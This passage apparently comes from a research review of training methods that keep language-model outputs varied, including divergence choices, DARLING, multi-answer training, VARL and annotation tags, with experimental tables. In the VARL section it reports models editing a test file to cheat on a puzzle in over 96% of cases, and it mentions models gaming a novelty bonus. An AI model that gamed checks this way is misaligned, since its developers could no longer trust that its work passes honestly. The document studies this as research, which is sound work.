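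The two failures can occur separately. When a Llama model was asked to name a random US state, it ranked the valid tokens above all the invalid ones, and setting the cutoff right after the last valid token gave perfect variety without errors. But the right cutoff changes from one token to the next, and ordinary sampling rules can't locate it.

Small losses of variety also multiply. If a model avoids errors by giving up half the good continuations at each of ten points, it can produce only one in 1,024 of the good texts.

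In another test, a filter restricted the first two tokens of the continuation to ones the judge had approved. Embedding distance was 0.40 with this filter, 0.33 with the best top-*k* setting and 0.25 with no filter. The spread around each figure was 0.11 to 0.15, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, the model evidently had other good continuations available that sampling rules couldn't pick out. Training is needed to make them more likely without also making errors more likely.

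### Changing the divergence

Maximizing reward with the usual KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing KL(π ‖ π\*), the divergence of the policy from the best policy. This *reverse KL* averages over the policy's answers, so a correct answer that the policy never gives adds nothing to it directly. *Forward KL*, KL(π\* ‖ π), averages over the best policy's answers and becomes infinite if the policy leaves one out. In the earlier example with three correct answers, a policy that always writes A has a reverse KL of only 0.41 from the filtered model.

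Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take the filtered model *p* as the target and use a family of divergences that runs from forward KL (α = 0) to reverse KL (α = 1). Each answer earns

$$R(y) = \min\left(\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\ 10\right)$$

The method estimates *p* for a correct answer by dividing the answer's probability under the base model by the estimated share of the base model's answers that are correct. For a wrong answer, *p* is zero, so the reward is −1.

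Suppose the filtered model gives A a probability of 67% and B 17%, but the policy has drifted to 98% for A and 1% for B. With α = 0.25, the reward is −0.25 for A and 7.2 for B, which pushes the policy back towards B. With α = 0.999, both rewards are almost exactly 0, so the reward only separates right answers from wrong ones, as an ordinary checker does.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, using about 10,000 problems, and tested it on 200 others.

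| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely answers | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

The model trained with α = 0.25 solved the most problems, but only four more than the untrained model, and its single-attempt accuracy was eight points lower than GRPO's. The bonus for unlikely answers did about as well as α = 0.9, but the run with the bonus sampled 32 answers per problem instead of 4, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The strong KL penalty also preserved coverage, unlike the very weak one that Yue and colleagues tried.

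If a model could represent the filtered model exactly, every α would have the same best policy. The differences must therefore come from what the model can represent or from how training proceeds. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open which matters more, and they tested only one model on one kind of task.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses forward KL more selectively. Before training, the model answers each question eight times. Questions it nearly always gets right form the easier set, and the rest form the harder set. On the harder set, the model trains on correctness with no divergence penalty. On the easier set, it gets no reward, and training only keeps it close to its earlier correct answers. With forward KL, the part of the loss that training can change is −log π(*y*), averaged over those answers, so this step amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's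 own past successes. A second version uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries. "Greedy" accuracy is again the accuracy when the model always chooses the most probable token. The last column shows average coverage on six sets of mathematics problems; the training included no mathematics.

| Training | Greedy accuracy, queries | Pass@16, queries | Coverage, mathematics |
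|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 60.2% |

The direction of the KL divergence made almost no difference on queries but a difference of more than 12 points on mathematics, so the main benefit here seems to be that the model forgets less of what it could already do. Coverage of queries still fell below its starting level. Applying both kinds of training to every question raised coverage to 76.6% but lowered greedy accuracy to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

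### Rewarding unusual good answers

Another approach keeps the same algorithm but gives larger rewards for good answers that the model seldom produces. The Lean experiment's bonus for unlikely answers and GX-Chen and colleagues' rescaling of rewards both use the model's probabilities to identify these answers. But low probability is a crude guide to novelty, since an old idea in odd wording is also improbable.

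DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), compares meanings. A classifier decides whether two answers to the same prompt are equivalent. An answer's distinctness is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it, and the reward is

$$\text{quality} \times \text{distinctness}$$

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them make the same pun on "bug". Each of these two differs from two of the three other jokes, so its distinctness is 2/3. The remaining two jokes each have a distinctness of 1. If one of the "bug" jokes has a quality of 0.9, it gets a reward of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, which is less than the 0.7 that a unique joke with a quality of 0.7 gets.

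The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 real chat prompts and used a reward model to score quality. They removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation because dividing by it magnifies noise in the reward model's scores.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
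| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely answers | 45.6% | 3.53 |
| DARLING with the division | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Training with ordinary GRPO on a preference reward removed more than half of the distinct answers, while DARLING kept them all. More than half of DARLING's gain in quality over GRPO came from dropping the division, but the full gain in variety required both changes. On one set of hard prompts, DARLING's win rate was 31.1% and GRPO's was 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

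The count of distinct answers may overstate how varied DARLING's answers are, because DARLING's classifier learned from the same human labels as the one NoveltyBench uses. Lee, Kim and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they rewarded varied approaches to mathematics.

Coverage in mathematics can be measured without the classifier. For mathematics problems, DARLING multiplied distinctness by a simple correctness reward. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, average pass@1 on four competitions was 26.9%, against 23.4% with GRPO, and pass@128 was 61.0% against 53.4%. Rewarding unusual word sequences instead worked much less well. The model earned the bonus by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell to 22.5%.

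### Several answers in one response

All of these methods reward answers one at a time, so a user still has to sample repeatedly to see the variety. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to list *K* different answers in a single response, each with a confidence *q*. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - z_i)^2$$

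In the earlier example, where A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, RLCR's best policy was always to answer A with 70% confidence. With *K* = 2, listing both answers with their true probabilities earns an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.60 for listing A and an answer that is never right, at 0% confidence. Training therefore now rewards the model for including B and stating how likely it is.

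Qwen3-8B was trained to give three answers. In one test, it had to suggest possible diagnoses from a short description of a patient, and several could count as correct.

| Model | Share of answers that were right | First answer right | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to give one answer, sampled three times | 62% | 50% | 1,191 |
| Same model, asked for three answers | 67% | 42% | 695 |
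| Trained to give three answers | 79% | 42% | 677 |

The "first answer" is the one listed first in a multi-answer response, or one picked at random from repeated samples. First-answer accuracy fell by eight points when the single-answer model had to list three diagnoses, so the loss seems to come more from the format than from the training. In 30 answers per patient, the model trained on sets named about eight different diagnoses, and the single-answer model named about four.

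On short programming tasks, first-answer accuracy rose instead, from 29% to 49%. The apparent variety there is less convincing, because the researchers count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ. In their example of three "different" programs that compare the lengths of two numbers, two use the same method of converting each number to text and counting the characters.

Calibration results were mixed. On diagnoses, the calibration error of the top answer was 0.01, about the same as with RLCR. On trivia questions with missing information, it was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for RLCR. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Training could in principle have corrected this, but the model hardly ever produced lower totals.

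### Comparing a model's answers with people's

A classifier that sees many stories can detect the repetition that raters miss. VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way* by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), trains a second model, the *discriminator*, to tell human-written outputs from the policy's. The policy earns

$$R = z \times D$$

where *z* is 1 if the output passes the check and *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. For a feature that occurs in a share ρ of human outputs and a share π of the policy's, an ideal discriminator gives

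$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

Suppose the discriminator looks only at a story's tone. If 10% of human stories and 50% of the policy's are ominous, an ominous story gets a *D* of 0.17. A story whose tone appears in 30% of human stories and 10% of the policy's gets 0.75. The policy therefore earns less reward for features it overuses and more for those it underuses, until the two distributions match.

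The experiment used stories from Reddit and started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The "check" was a judge model that compared each story with a human one, so this part of the reward was a preference reward. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories were ominous, and their features varied less than those of stories from any other method tested.

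VARL also raised the share of faulty programs that the model repaired correctly from 50% to 65%, while keeping the edits small. Training on tests alone taught the model to rewrite whole programs. In a number puzzle where the model could cheat by editing the test file, it cheated in 1% of cases after VARL training. When only correctness was rewarded, the rate stayed above 96% even with a KL penalty, perhaps because a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. VARL's result on this puzzle depended on giving the model mostly honest examples to imitate.

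The method is harder to run than the others. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied on their length, and the policy's stories alternated between short and long. Giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier, but this does little to make the policy match anything the summaries leave out.

### Tags, prompts and a choice of models

Supervised fine-tuning often removes more variety than reinforcement learning, and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* addresses that stage. During pretraining, short tags for features such as topic, location and characters precede each passage, so the model learns to write tags before text. During fine-tuning, tags also precede each example answer, but the loss excludes them. The model therefore learns how to answer given the tags, without learning the narrow range of subjects in the examples. When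 asked for a story, it might first write the tags "Baghdad" and "Mir Hussein", then a story that matches them.

For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the entropy of story features was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with tags. Tags therefore recovered about 85% of the lost entropy, while average accuracy on standard benchmarks was nearly unchanged, at 62.3% against 62.4%. Adding tags only during fine-tuning recovered much less variety, so developers would have to pretrain a model with them. The paper didn't test reinforcement learning, which could narrow the choice of tags if it rewards tags and answer together.

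*Verbalized Sampling* needs no training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed it along with their account of typicality bias. The user asks the model for several answers with their probabilities and picks one at random. The idea is that a model whose answers have narrowed gives its most typical joke when asked for one, but gives different jokes when asked for a list, because a typical list of jokes is varied.

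Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) got the most varied sets by asking for all the answers in one prompt, rather than one or two at a time. Those results don't isolate what the stated probabilities add. In the study of tags, asking instruction-tuned models for many stories at once made their stories more varied, but still less varied than those of base models.

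Liu and colleagues also compared 18 models and found that none was best for every prompt. They scored each set of 50 answers by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a share of the highest possible total. On real chat prompts, the best single model scored 23.8%, and choosing the best model for each prompt in hindsight gave 33.0%. A program trained to choose the model in advance scored 26.3%, achieving just over a quarter of the possible gain.

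### When variety is wanted

Moral questions seem suited to varied answers, since reasonable people disagree about them. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) expected a diversity-seeking method to have an advantage on such questions. They tested FlowRL, which aims to give each answer a probability proportional to exp(β*r), where β here multiplies the reward r, so that answers with equal rewards become equally likely. A small judge model set the reward by checking each answer against a detailed list of criteria.

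Across two models and two sets of moral questions, FlowRL, which seeks diverse answers, scored between 0.60 and 0.72, GRPO between 0.53 and 0.60, and DAPO between 0.67 and 0.76. FlowRL scored higher than GRPO and lower than DAPO in every comparison. In six cases where high-scoring answers were mapped by meaning, answers to moral questions clustered more tightly than solutions to mathematics problems, which may explain why seeking diversity gave no clear advantage.

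This is good evidence that a model can score well on such a test without a method designed for diversity, but weaker evidence that variety doesn't matter for moral questions. The scores are averages over single answers, so they don't measure variety. The clustering may also come from the criteria, because answers that must mention the same considerations will resemble each other. DAPO's looser upper clipping limit also helps to preserve entropy, so it isn't a pure example of the opposite approach.

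Variety is more useful when wrong answers can be discarded. In the Lean experiment, GRPO's model did better with a single attempt at a proof, but the untrained model caught up by 16 attempts. Because a proof checker can discard the failed attempts, the extra variety has almost no downside there. On factual questions without a checker, it mostly means more wrong answers.

In the diagnosis experiment, more of the model's three diagnoses were right when it had trained on sets, which would help a doctor deciding which tests to order. But a patient who reads only the first diagnosis would have done better with the model that gave one answer.
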